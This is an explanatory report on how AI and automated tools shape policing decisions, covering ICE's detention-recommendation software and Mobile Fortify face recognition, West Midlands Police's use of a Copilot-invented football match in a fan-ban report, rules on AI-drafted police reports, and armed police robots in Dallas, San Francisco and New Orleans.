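Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the American agency that arrests and deports people who are in the country unlawfully, has used two tools whose outputs officers are unlikely to reject. The first is a detention program that, after 2017, could make only one substantive recommendation, which was to detain. The second is a phone app that identifies people by their faces. According to a member of Congress, ICE officials called its matches "definitive". In both cases an officer still makes the formal decision.

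### The detention program

ICE can hold people in civil detention while an immigration court decides whether to deport them. In many cases the law lets ICE release them instead, sometimes on bond, which is money they lose if they fail to appear. Officers must decide each case individually.

In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE, adopted the Risk Classification Assessment, a program to advise officers on this choice. It assessed the risk that a person would disappear before the hearing and the danger they posed to others. DHS meant the program to reduce detention by limiting it to people who posed one of those risks (Koulish and Evans 2022, *Punishing with Impunity*). Outsiders could not see how it reached its recommendations until *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish 2020) published its method. At the time, DHS was arresting as many as 500,000 migrants a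 year and detaining more than 350,000.

By then ICE had narrowed what the program could recommend. According to *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention*, a study of the system, the program stopped recommending release on bond under President Obama. In June 2017, under President Trump, it stopped recommending release for anyone, even people it rated lowest risk. That left detention without bond as its only substantive recommendation.

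The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) had to sue to get records from ICE's New York office. The data showed that from 2017 the office had almost stopped releasing people before their hearings, according to NYCLU's page on the class action that followed, *Jose L. Velesaca v. Decker et al*. ICE had released between 30 and 40 per cent of people in 2013 and 2014, but only 1 or 2 per cent in 2018 and 2019, according to Midpage's summary of the court's opinion in the same case, *Velesaca v. Wolf* (2020).

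In 2020 the plaintiffs won a preliminary injunction, an order that protects people while a case continues. That December NYCLU (2020) asked the court to enforce it. An official testifying for ICE had said that the agency had not identified any substantive policy or practice to change in response. ICE was still using the 2017 version of the program, which also rated significantly more people as risks than the earlier version had. An officer who ignored the recommendation and looked at the risk rating was therefore also more likely to see an unfavourable result.

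### Advice that never varies

A program that makes the same recommendation for everyone gives an officer no information about any individual. For example, if ICE arrests 100 people and a careful officer would release 35 of them, a program that recommends detention for all 100 does not help the officer identify those 35.

The recommendation still influences the result, because an officer who wants to release someone has to overrule the program. If that person disappears, the file will show that the officer did so. If an officer follows the program and detains someone needlessly, nothing in the file marks the decision as a mistake. New York's officers would have had to overrule the program in about a third of cases to keep releasing 35 people in 100, but they released one or two in 100.

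Spanish officers also rarely change VioGén's scores, possibly because most of the scores are right. That defence does not work for ICE's program, which recommended detention even for the people it rated safest. Under the EU Court of Justice's reasoning in the SCHUFA case, advice that officers follow 98 or 99 times in 100 could count as the decision itself.

The program may not fully explain the fall in releases in New York. The plaintiffs alleged that in mid-2017 the New York office adopted an unwritten policy of refusing release. If so, officers may have been obeying their managers. The earlier end to bond recommendations may also explain part of the fall. ICE's other offices had the same software, so comparing them with New York would help. If releases fell as sharply everywhere, the program or a national policy is the likelier cause, and if they fell only in New York, the local office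 is. The legal objection is the same either way, because an officer who signs an answer fixed in advance has not made an individual decision.

Changing the software also made the policy harder to see. A written order to stop releasing people would have been an obvious target for a lawsuit. The software change tended to have the same effect, but lawyers and researchers had to file records requests to get the evidence.

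### How Mobile Fortify works

ICE's other tool, Mobile Fortify, identifies people in the street. An officer points a phone at someone's face, and the app searches a bank of 200 million images. If it finds a match, it shows the person's name, date of birth, nationality and immigration file number, and whether an immigration judge has ordered their deportation. These details come from user manuals seen by the technology news site 404 Media and described in its article *Inside ICE's Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images*. If there is no match, the app shows nothing more about the person, according to a guide from Just Futures Law (2026), an immigrant rights group.

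Customs and Border Protection (CBP) developed the Mobile Fortify app, and DHS launched it around June 2025. Officers had used it more than 100,000 times by January 2026, according to *Illinois v Trump Administration* (2026), a complaint by the state of Illinois and the city of Chicago against DHS and its agencies. Some of the images come from a system that checks travellers at airports and borders. American citizens could decline that check, and CBP deleted their photographs after confirming their identity. Nobody can decline a Mobile Fortify scan, and DHS keeps the photographs for 15 years, including those of citizens.

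A search this large needs very accurate software. If the app wrongly matched two strangers once in a billion comparisons, someone with no photograph in the database would have about an 18 per cent chance of matching one of the 200 million images. At one error in 100 billion comparisons, the chance would be 0.2 per cent, or about 200 wrong matches in every 100,000 scans of people not in the database. These rates are illustrative, and the real one would depend on the app's settings, the light and the angle of the face.

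Even a correct match can mislead an officer if the record is out of date. For example, the database may hold a photograph of a woman from when she entered the country on a visa, but not show that she has since become a citizen.

The app can also clear people. According to the Illinois complaint, agents in Chicago stopped Jesus Gutierrez, a citizen, on his way home from the gym. He had no identification, so they handcuffed him in their car and scanned his face, then accepted that he was a citizen. A quick scan is better for a citizen than hours in custody, but the agents handcuffed Gutierrez before they had any match.

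### A match against a birth certificate

In a statement reported by Common Dreams, Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said that ICE officials had described an apparent match as a "definitive" determination of a person's status. He said they had also told the committee that an officer may ignore evidence of citizenship, including a birth certificate, if the app identifies the person as an alien (a non-citizen).

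This is Thompson's account of what officials said, not a published rule. The department's privacy analysis, written in February 2025 before the app's launch, describes a more modest purpose, with agents using the app to "determine or verify the individual's identity". The department accepted that some of the people they photographed would be citizens. Illinois and Chicago allege that DHS has identified no policy that limits or governs the app's use. If so, officers have no written instructions for when the app's result conflicts with a document.

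A birth certificate is evidence that the app did not produce. It has no photograph, so it does not prove that the person holding it is the person it names, which is some reason to trust a match over it. But an officer who doubts the certificate can ask questions, call a relative or check other records. Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the ACLU, notes that American police widely accept that face recognition results need careful treatment. Detroit's detectives are not allowed to hold a lineup based on a match alone.

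### The Oregon arrests

A federal case in Oregon shows how uncertain a face match can be. In late 2025 ICE officers in Woodburn saw a man get into a white van. They ran the number plate, found that the registered owner was on a list of targets, and followed the van without confirming who was driving. During the arrests an officer photographed a woman identified in court papers as M-J-M-A-. Mobile Fortify returned only a "similar person", and the officer "wasn't sure if it was her or not". A second search returned somebody else, according to Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*.

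The two searches pointed to different people, so at least one result was wrong. 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*, which apparently describes the same arrest, reports that a CBP official testified both names were wrong. The court noted that nothing short of fingerprinting would have established who she was. According to the Illinois complaint, Mobile Fortify can also scan fingerprints, so the officers may have had a better check on the same phone.

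Officers had used another app, Elite, to help choose where to go. It plots people with an "immigration nexus" on a map, which could mean any past dealing with the immigration authorities, even by someone who had arrived lawfully and later become a citizen. One witness said that Elite's leads were, "generally speaking", not accurate. An agent also testified that his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day, which would leave little time to resolve doubts about a match.

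The legal problem goes beyond accuracy. Immigration officers may arrest someone without a warrant only if they have probable cause to believe the person is both in the country unlawfully and likely to escape before the officers can get a warrant. The table shows how much of this a face match can establish.

| What the officer needs to know | What a match provides | What the officer still has to check |
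|---|---|---|
| Who the person is | A possible name | Whether the app has found a look-alike |
| Whether they are in the country unlawfully | An immigration record | Whether the record is accurate and up to date |
| Whether they are likely to escape before a warrant arrives | Very little | Their home, work, family and behaviour |

The last row matters most because even perfect software would leave it almost empty. The app includes no questions about a person's work or relationships. In another case, a judge wrote that a few questions would have shown that a man ICE had handcuffed owned a business and had a fiancée in Chicago.

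In September 2025 DHS posted on X that it uses "reasonable suspicion", a lower standard than probable cause, to make immigration arrests and that the Supreme Court had vindicated it. Under that standard, a "similar person" result might do much to justify an arrest. Federal judges in Colorado and Washington, D.C., rejected ICE's practices later that year. The Colorado judge found that agents routinely failed to assess whether a person would escape, and the Washington judge found that DHS had adopted a standard lower than probable cause.

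At oral argument in the Oregon case, the plaintiffs' lawyers accused ICE of arresting people first and justifying it later. Government lawyers answered that a January memo from ICE's acting director, Todd Lyons, had fixed the problem by requiring agents to assess and record the likelihood of escape for every warrantless arrest. Judge Mustafa Kasubhai suggested that the memo did not match what agents had been doing on the street. In February 2026 he granted a preliminary injunction, concluding that ICE had probably made unlawful warrantless arrests in Oregon. The ruling concerns how officers make arrests, so they can follow it and still use the app.

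### The withdrawn directive and the White House rules

DHS Directive 026-11, issued in September 2023, prohibited using face recognition as the sole basis for any law enforcement or civil enforcement action. It also required the department to test the technology for bias and its privacy and civil rights offices to review every use. According to the Illinois complaint, DHS withdrew the directive by 14 February 2025, about four months before it launched Mobile Fortify. State limits on face matches, such as Maryland's, do not govern federal agents.

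In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for federal agencies' use of AI. It treats an AI system as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight and offer a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirements.

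If ICE treats a match as definitive, the match is a principal basis for the arrest, so the memorandum should apply. But an agency could meet all these requirements and still let officers arrest people on a match alone, because the memorandum lets agencies decide what human oversight suits each system, whereas the old directive set a limit on the evidence. A right to appeal also does little for someone who has already been arrested, though it may shorten their detention.

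### Local police

Local officers are getting similar tools. The public radio station WCLK (2026) reports that about 1,300 police agencies take part in a federal programme that lets their officers arrest immigrants for ICE during routine duties. A DHS privacy document describes an app for these officers, the ICE Task Force Module, which compares a face with more than 250 million government images (Michigan Public, *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*, 2026). Nate Wessler of the ACLU told 404 Media that the app would draw police into immigration decisions they have no training to make (Cox, *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, 2026). The DHS document gives September 2025 as the launch date, so police may already be using the app.

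Another app for local police, CBP's Mobile Identify, went further and turned a match into an instruction. After the officer scanned a face, it displayed an instruction either to contact ICE so that the agency could detain the person, or to let the person go, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*. An officer who sees only that instruction can disobey it, but has no photographs to compare and no way to check whether the record is out of date.

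### Courts and Congress

Illinois and Chicago sued in January 2026, four months after a large enforcement operation began in the Chicago area, asking a court to limit how federal agents stopped, scanned and arrested people. Judge Sara Ellis dismissed the case at the end of November. Bott's *Judge Axes Illinois' Challenge To Immigration Crackdown* (2026) reports that she found the operation had largely subsided by the time they sued, and that the risk of future misconduct was too speculative to give them standing, the right to bring the case. La Nación's *Pritzker vs. Mullin* (2026) reports that Ellis said her decision did not endorse the agents' conduct. The state and city have until 1 February 2027 to file a new version.

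Many of the agents had moved to Minnesota by then. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) reports that agents used Mobile Fortify throughout the operation there, which the city of Minneapolis estimates led to 4,000 arrests. Agents can use a phone app wherever they are sent, so a lawsuit about one city can fail to reach the operation it was meant to stop. The Oregon plaintiffs got further because they included someone agents had arrested.

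Congress could restrict the app nationwide. Thompson and two other House Democrats asked DHS for its legal basis for using Mobile Fortify inside the country, according to 404 Media's *Congress Pushes DHS for Details on ICE’s New Facial Recognition App*. In January 2026, Thompson introduced a bill that would stop DHS from using such apps except at ports of entry and require it to destroy biometric data collected from citizens, as Biometric Update's *Lawmakers move to rein in ICE’s use of mobile facial recognition* reports. The bill would not need to set how much weight officers on the street should give a match, because they could no longer use the apps there.

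## West Midlands Police: who answers for a false AI-generated claim

One reason to require a person to make the decision is that somebody can then explain it. In January 2026 the chief constable of West Midlands Police, which covers Birmingham, incorrectly told Parliament that a false claim in a police report had not come from AI. He retired ten days later. Nobody had been arrested, but the police had used the report to support barring an Israeli club's supporters from a football match.

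### From a search to a police report

Aston Villa, a Birmingham club, was due to play Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November 2025. On 5 September the force's intelligence manager used Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant, to find out when Maccabi had last played in Britain. The answer included a match against the London club West Ham United that never took place. According to a letter to MPs from the chief constable, Craig Guildford (2026), the manager emailed the result that day to the silver commander, who was planning the police operation and put it in the plan, and the manager repeated it to senior officers at a meeting on 17 September.

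On 23 October the match appeared in a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel that advises Birmingham City Council on safety at sports grounds. Nobody at the force had caught the mistake in nearly seven weeks, although either club's fixture list would have exposed it. The email to the silver commander contained search results, but the report stated the match as fact, and its readers could not tell that it came from Copilot.

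The false match did not persuade the group to impose the ban. Sir Andy Cooke, then head of the police inspectorate HMICFRS, reviewed recordings of the meetings. Cooke (2026) explains in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* that the group decided on 16 October to give visiting fans no tickets, and that the police briefing that day did not include the West Ham claim. After public criticism, the group met again on 24 October for what its chair called "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". The police used the written report to argue for keeping the ban. But the false match had been in the police plan since September, so the commanders knew of the claim when they recommended the ban.

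### Separating the AI error from the rest

Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the report and links only the West Ham match to Copilot. Most of the others concern violence in Amsterdam in November 2024, when Maccabi played the Dutch club Ajax. AI may have contributed to some of those too, because the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by the MPs who oversee policing, says confidential evidence traced some of the force's key claims about Amsterdam to a Copilot query. It does not say exactly which ones.

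| What the police report said | What Cooke found | Link to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Maccabi last played in Britain against West Ham in November 2023 | There was no such match | Copilot search on 5 September |
| The Dutch deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders said 1,200, and that they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris | None known; Guildford called the figure a "professional assumption" |
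| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | Somebody threw a Maccabi fan into a canal, apparently a pro-Palestinian group | Possible |
| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss | Possible |

The Amsterdam claims mattered more than the West Ham match because the force's view of the violence in Amsterdam was the "tipping point" for recommending a ban. Copilot may have supplied the river claim, which presented the victim's side as the attackers. But police used the claim even though they had official Dutch reports that contradicted it.

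Cooke attributes this to confirmation bias, the habit of favouring information that fits what one already believes. Officers had come to see Maccabi's fans as unusually dangerous, so they had little reason to question a claim that fitted that view. Confirmation bias predates AI, but an assistant that answers any question fluently gives people more material that can confirm their beliefs.

Other failings had nothing to do with Copilot. An officer threw away the handwritten notes of a video meeting with Dutch commanders after turning them into an email, so inspectors could not establish what the Dutch had said. The Dutch were the only foreign police the force spoke to, although Maccabi had played elsewhere in Europe more recently. The force did not consult Birmingham's Jewish community until after it had recommended the ban, but told the advisory group that Jewish groups had raised concerns.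 It also had intelligence that some local people were calling on others to "arm themselves" before the match, but its case to the group focused on the danger from Maccabi's fans. Cooke found no evidence that antisemitism had played a part.

Without Copilot, the force would probably still have recommended a ban, because the recommendation followed the meeting with the Dutch and the bias would have affected how officers read any source. The force's intelligence unit should have validated the material in the report, an ordinary check that could have caught errors from both Copilot and bias, but some of the material bypassed the unit. The officer in charge of intelligence for the match took no part in writing the report.

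### What the force told Parliament

The Sunday Times reported in November 2025 that Dutch police did not recognise parts of the report. On 1 December the MPs asked Guildford about the West Ham match. He blamed "social media scraping" and denied that anyone had used AI to search. On 6 January he told them that the force did not use AI and that the reference to the match had come from a Google search. He told Cooke's inspectors the same, but another interviewee told them that the match was "an AI hallucination" from Copilot, a false statement made up by the program.

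Guildford says he learned of the Copilot search on 9 January, and he wrote to correct his evidence three days later. The Home Affairs Committee accepted that he had not intentionally misled it, because staff had not at first told him about the search, which appears to have been unauthorised. But others in the force knew about it by 6 January, and the committee had asked him about AI a month earlier. The committee described "a remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

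Even an accurate answer about Google would not have ruled out AI. Solicitors Journal's *AI under the radar* notes that Google now puts AI-generated summaries in its search results and that Microsoft has built Copilot into its web browser. Staff may not know that they used AI, so a chief who wants to know whether it shaped a report has to ask what they read and where it came from.

On 14 January, the day Cooke's letter appeared, the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, said she had lost confidence in Guildford. Only the elected police and crime commissioner, Simon Foster, could dismiss him. Foster did not do so, and Guildford retired two days later, blaming a "political and media frenzy". He was expected to receive his full pension, according to The Independent's *Ex-West Midlands Police chief could still face conduct probe despite retirement*. He left with almost £60,000, as Wood (2026) reported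 in *Police chief who presided over Maccabi-Villa scandal walked away from job*.

Three days after Guildford retired, Foster referred his conduct to the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police watchdog. In August the IOPC (2026) announced that it was investigating Guildford, three serving officers and a staff member. Guildford, one of the officers and the staff member may have committed gross misconduct, which can lead to dismissal. The watchdog alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The officer allegedly failed to ensure the report was accurate, and Guildford may have failed to scrutinise it. The IOPC has not yet decided whether anyone has a case to answer. Guildford cannot be dismissed because he has retired, but a panel could find that he would have been, which would bar him from working for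 the police again.

### The argument for a named officer

The argument that a person must answer for every enforcement decision has three premises:

1. Police who use coercion against someone must be able to justify it to that person.
2. A justification consists of reasons that somebody can give and defend.
3. Only people and institutions can be questioned, disciplined or sued.

If all three are true, police may not use coercion based on a machine's output alone, because the machine cannot be held accountable for it, so a person must adopt the reasons as their own.

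English law already reflects the first premise, since officers must tell people why they are arresting them. The main objection is that police sometimes have to keep intelligence secret. That can justify giving their reasons later, or only to a judge, but not acting without reasons.

The second premise is easier to attack, because software can produce reasons too. Copilot could have written a fluent paragraph defending the false claim about the West Ham match, and officers sometimes invent their reasons after the event. But when an officer gives a reason in court, lawyers can ask what the officer knew at the time and check the answer against records and other witnesses. An officer who lies can lose their job or go to prison. Software can't be punished in these ways, which is why the argument needs the third premise.

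The third premise allows an institution to answer, so the three premises do not show that an individual officer must. West Midlands Police answered as an institution, through its chief constable, who twice gave a wrong answer because he did not know what the intelligence manager had done. If each piece of work has a name attached, a court or committee knows whom to ask. For arrests in England and Wales, the law already makes an individual, the arresting officer, answerable.

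To trace the false claim in Birmingham, a Maccabi supporter would have needed the name of whoever supplied it and a record of their source, as well as the name of the final decision-maker. Mahmood told the Commons that the council had made the decision after advice from the safety group, which had acted on the police recommendation. Foster told MPs that responsibility lay with the group and that the ban was "not a decision of West Midlands Police". He was formally right, but Cooke thought the police had presented their case so forcefully that the group had "little or no option" but to accept it. A supporter who asked the council for its reasons would have reached an official who had never heard of the Copilot search.

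### The moral crumple zone

Naming an officer can also protect everyone else. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the human nearest to an automated system takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, while the system and its makers escape it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

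One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A control panel light went out when the system signaled a valve to close. The valve had stuck open, but the operators took the unlit light to mean that it had closed. Much of the blame fell on them, although the designers had given them a misleading panel.

The intelligence manager in Birmingham does not fit this description well. Nobody at the force could stop Copilot from inventing a match, but the manager could have checked the answer before emailing it, and had weeks to correct it afterwards. The blame also spread beyond the manager, since the chief constable left and the watchdog is investigating senior officers. Public blame moved up to Guildford, the best-known name, and Solicitors Journal even says, wrongly, that Cooke found he had compiled the false intelligence himself.

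Spain's VioGén officers, who answer for scores they are not allowed to lower, are closer to Elish's description. So is a face examiner whose managers allow ten seconds for each match. If that examiner wrongly approves a match, a disciplinary panel can punish them, but the arrested person learns nothing useful because the examiner can give no reason beyond the software's result. The examiner's signature then fails the second premise of the argument for accountability. A signature merely identifies someone to blame if the person signing had no real chance to reject the output.

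### Duties for chiefs, buyers and vendors

One reply to Elish's problem is to give duties to the people who choose and build the tools as well. Solicitors Journal argues that public bodies need rules, risk assessments and training for AI because staff start using everyday tools at work without anyone planning it. HMICFRS's final report on the case, published in September 2026, calls on chief constables to put robust quality checks around any intelligence product or risk assessment that staff prepare with AI, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). It also calls for members of safety advisory groups to declare their use of AI and have a person verify the output.

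The law already divides responsibility to some extent. In England and Wales, someone suing over a wrongful arrest normally sues the chief constable, who is legally liable for wrongs that officers commit on duty, while individual officers face any disciplinary action. In the United States, the person usually sues the officer, who may have immunity, so the claim can fail without anyone having to defend the choice of software.

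Vendors are harder to hold accountable. A police force can require a face recognition vendor by contract to report known faults and keep logs, but a company that sells a general assistant to millions of offices cannot know that somebody will use an answer about football in a police risk assessment. The company could still be required to show the source of each factual claim. That would have helped here, because a source for a match that never happened would have been missing or wrong. The IOPC investigates only the police, so its inquiry cannot decide whether Microsoft should have done more.

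Spreading duties lets each person blame the next, as the council, the group and the police could in Birmingham. The best answer is to make people responsible for what they control. The officer would answer for checking the claim and deciding to act on it, the chief for which tools staff may use and how they are trained, and the vendor for faults it knew about or should have found. No one could then use another's failure as a defence.

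### Signing for a report that AI drafted

These questions arise most often with police reports, because an officer may sign several in a shift and prosecutors rely on them. California Penal Code section 13663, added in 2025 by Senate Bill 524, requires every police agency to have a policy on AI-written reports. Each report must disclose the use of AI, and the agency must record who used the tool, who edited the report and what video footage went into it, according to Police1's *San Diego PD prohibits use of AI in report writing*. The officer must sign to confirm that they have reviewed the report and that its facts are true. The agency must keep the first AI draft, which lets a defence lawyer see what the officer changed.

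The section sets no penalty for an officer who breaks these rules, so discipline is up to the department. California also makes it a crime for an officer to knowingly make a material false statement in a crime report. An officer who misses an AI error has not knowingly made a false statement. But one who signs without reading the report has made a false statement about reviewing it, and the signature makes that easier to prove. That officer may also lose credibility as a witness, since prosecutors generally have to tell the defence about an officer's past dishonesty.

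The San Francisco Police Department's *Interim Department Artificial Intelligence Guidance* goes further for sworn documents. Officers may not use AI to create anything they must attest to under penalty of perjury, including warrants and incident reports. The stated reason is the risk of leaking confidential information. A stronger reason is that California's perjury law treats an unqualified statement that the witness does not know to be true like one they know to be false, so an officer who swears to an unchecked AI sentence takes a serious personal risk. The chief may suspend the bar on AI-written reports during trials of new technology.

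San Diego's police have the broadest ban of the three. The San Diego Police Department's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use and Prohibitions* (2026), an order issued in June, does not authorise any generative AI program to write reports, search warrants or other official documents. Staff may not use generative AI, or upload official information to any AI program, without a specific department directive. The order names Copilot. City permission does not replace this directive, although officers may use tools with AI components that the city has approved under its surveillance ordinance.

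| Rule | What the officer must do | What happens to an officer who breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| California, section 13663 | Disclose the AI and sign that the facts are true | No penalty in the section; department discipline, or prosecution for a knowing falsehood |
| San Francisco notice | Write sworn documents without AI, except in reports covered by an approved trial | The officer is "held responsible for compliance"; the notice names no penalty |
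| San Diego order | Use no generative AI without a department directive | The order names no penalty, which leaves ordinary discipline |

San Diego's order would have forbidden the search that produced the West Ham match. California's section would probably not have covered it, because a risk assessment for a football match is not a crime report. But the search seems to have been unauthorised already, and a ban gives staff who break it a reason to keep quiet. West Midlands Police has since barred AI from similar intelligence work. It can check the logs on its own computers for breaches, but it will not see searches on personal phones. A rule that also required a source for every factual claim in a report would catch an invented match even if nobody admitted using AI.

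## Armed police robots and drones: Dallas, San Francisco and proposed bans

Most police AI advises an officer, who then acts. With an armed robot, an officer usually decides to use force and the machine delivers it. A rule requiring a human decision therefore does not limit most armed robots, so cities and states that want to limit them have to ban the weapons themselves.

The weapons at issue in Dallas and San Francisco were remotely operated, meaning that a person aims and fires them from a distance. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks a target without further human action. People often confuse the two because a machine can move by itself without choosing whom to attack. Truthout's *First Came the Flock Cameras. Now Local Cops Want Autonomous Drones* reports that more than 1,000 American police forces and other emergency services have Federal Aviation Administration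 permission to run drones that navigate with AI. Such a drone flies itself to an emergency while a person watches the video. If a police force added an electric-shock weapon that only that person could fire, the drone would be an autonomous aircraft carrying a remotely operated weapon.

### The robot bomb in Dallas

On 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old Army reservist, shot dead five police officers as a Dallas protest against police shootings was ending. He then took cover in a community college, where negotiators talked to him for hours with a 44-foot corridor between them.

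The police chief, David Brown, later said the negotiations had failed. Officers improvised a plan in 15 or 20 minutes, according to DW's *Dallas police defend use of robot-bomb* (2016). They sent in a remote-controlled robot that the department had bought in 2008 and normally used to inspect suspected bombs. The Texas radio station KFYO reported that the robot carried about a pound of C4 explosive. Officers detonated the charge near Johnson and killed him. No American police force had killed anyone with a robot before.

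People made every decision that night, and they prepared the explosive, drove the robot and set off the charge. The law on deadly force depends on the threat a person poses, and Johnson had already killed five people and was still armed. Brown told reporters, "This wasn't an ethical dilemma for me." CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges* reports that a grand jury declined to charge the officers in 2018.

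The planning was much weaker than the legal case. Brown said his guidance was limited to asking how much explosive the officers were using and telling them not to bring the building down. Two students were hiding in the college during the standoff, too frightened to come out, and police found them the next morning. An explosion is harder to confine to one person than a rifle shot, and it can injure anyone near it or behind a thin wall. Nobody had written rules for this use of the robot, so none required the officers to check who else was in the building.

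Outsiders also had little evidence for judging whether police needed to act when they did. The authorities refused requests from the Associated Press and other news organisations for records, including transcripts of the negotiations, because the investigation was still open. The bomb may have saved lives if Johnson was about to attack again, but police might have been able to wait if he was trapped and officers could have moved out of his line of fire.

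### San Francisco votes twice

A 2021 California law, AB 481, requires police to list certain military-style equipment and get their elected governing body to approve a policy for using it. The law covers equipment police already own as well as new purchases, so San Francisco had to hold a public vote on police robots that had been in service for years. The department owned 17 ground robots, five of them broken, and used them mainly for dealing with bombs and hazardous materials.

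The department's first draft did not address whether robots could use force. California Globe reports that Aaron Peskin, a city supervisor, added the sentence "Robots shall not be used as a use of force against any person." The police replaced it with a sentence allowing officers to use robots for deadly force only when the risk to life was "imminent and outweighs any other force option available to SFPD".

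That wording is confusing because it compares a risk with a kind of force. It probably meant that officers had to consider alternatives first, but it did not clearly require them to try any. The draft also let police take robots to arrests and to searches under a warrant. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned in an appeal to residents (2022) that police could bring armed robots to all of these. The draft did allow that, but officers could have used the weapon to kill only if a life was at risk.

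On 29 November 2022 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors approved the police robot policy by eight votes to three. In the San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022), the chief, William Scott, called robots a last resort in a time of mass violence. Only he and two senior deputies could authorise using them as a potentially deadly force option. The department had no plans to arm robots with guns, but a robot might carry an explosive charge to break into a building or to "incapacitate or disorient" a dangerous person inside.

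The department classed such a charge as intermediate force, or as a higher type of force if it caused serious injury or death. Officers could not know the result when they set off the charge, so a commander could approve it as intermediate force and learn afterwards that it had killed somebody.

The plan drew protests and international news coverage. A week after the first vote, the board banned police from using robots for deadly force and sent the question back to a committee. Fortune's *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots* (2022), an Associated Press report, describes the vote as unanimous, while the EFF reports eight to three. These are probably different votes, since the unanimous one was on the whole equipment policy and the EFF names five supervisors who changed sides. One of the five was Peskin, who had written the original ban and then introduced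 the motion to allow deadly robots.

Officials who wanted to keep the permission argued that nothing substantive had changed in a week. The robots and the dangers were the same, but many residents had only just heard about this decision, and AB 481 exists to let the public influence such decisions. Supervisor Dean Preston said people had not had enough time to comment, although there had been 11 hearings on the equipment policy in general between May and December, according to the San Francisco Police Commission's *Law Enforcement Equipment Use Policy* (2023). The ban took effect in January 2023.

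### What San Francisco's ban leaves out

The San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy* states, "Robots will not be used as a deadly force option." This still allows police to use robots for less-lethal force, which is meant to incapacitate rather than kill. Peskin's original wording would have prohibited that too.

Oakland's police dropped the idea of arming robots with shotguns in October 2022 after public opposition, but the Associated Press reported that they chose pepper spray instead. San Francisco's police have two pan disrupters, devices that attach to a robot and use a shotgun cartridge to fire water at a suspicious package. The policy lists them among breaching tools, which officers may use in encounters with barricaded suspects. Officers may not use one to kill, but a jet fired through a door could seriously injure the person behind it.

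The ban also appears in a section on remotely piloted ground vehicles, so it does not cover drones. The department says it has no weaponised aircraft, and AB 481 would require a board vote before it bought any, but this protects residents only while the board is unwilling to approve armed drones. *EFF to San Francisco Police* (Lipton and Hussain, 2026) reports that the police began flying drones regularly about two years ago and have expanded their use faster than their written policy.

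### The argument for arming robots

The usual argument for armed police robots is that they protect officers, and a better version is that they also protect suspects. An officer in a doorway who sees a man reach into his jacket may have less than a second to decide whether to shoot. An operator watching through a robot's camera can wait to see whether the man pulls out a gun or a phone, because losing the robot costs only money.

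But this argument also weakens the legal case for killing the man. If the officer is somewhere safe, only a threat to someone else can justify deadly force. The rules for robots should therefore be stricter than the rules for officers. San Francisco's 2022 draft allowed a robot to kill to protect "members of the public or officers" but did not require police to consider whether the officers could move back.

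An unarmed robot provides much of the same benefit. It can look into a room while officers stay outside, or carry a phone to someone who has barricaded himself in. San Francisco kept these uses when it banned deadly force by robots. Supporters of arming robots need a case in which watching and talking are not enough, such as a gunman who is killing hostages. Taking 15 or 20 minutes to improvise a plan could be too slow then, so police would want a robot armed in advance. But a department that keeps an armed robot ready has a reason to take it to less serious incidents in case they get worse. The EFF calls this mission creep, and it is the strongest practical objection to an emergency exception.

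The Policing Project warns that officers may be more willing to use force against someone they see on a screen than against someone in front of them. In CBS News' *NYC Council member wants to ban NYPD from attempting to arm robots*, Eleni Manis of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York campaign group, made a similar point about officers who make life-or-death decisions remotely.

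Suppose that officers without robots use deadly force in 10 of every 100 standoffs, and that two of those 10 uses are mistakes. Suppose also that operators of armed robots, who have more time, make a mistake in only one use out of 10. Mistakes would fall from two to one if the operators also used force in 10 standoffs, but would rise to three if they used it in 30 because it is easier. If they used force in 20, there would be as many mistakes as without robots.

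These numbers are invented, and no real figures could replace them, because we cannot tell from one killing in Dallas whether armed robots lead police to use force more often. Departments have shown some restraint. The criminologist Michael White said that companies had made special explosive charges for ending standoffs, but that departments did not want them (Har and Lauer 2022, *San Francisco police approved to deploy 'killer robots'*).

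Other objections would apply to any weapon. The Policing Project notes that a robot's weapon could misfire or the robot could be hacked. Yoel Haile of the ACLU of Northern California pointed out in Axios' *New ordinance lets police robots use lethal force* (2022) that police kill Black people at more than twice the rate of white people. If robots made force easier to use, Black residents would probably suffer most of the additional harm, though the disparity does not show that a robot would be worse than an officer with a rifle.

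### New Orleans changes a manual

State law required a public vote before San Francisco police could arm a robot, but a change to one sentence in the New Orleans police manual loosened a ban on armed drones without a vote. The 2024 manual banned weapons on drones without exception. The New Orleans Police Department's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026), revised on 21 June, banned them only "without prior approval, in writing, from the Superintendent of Police", who heads the department.

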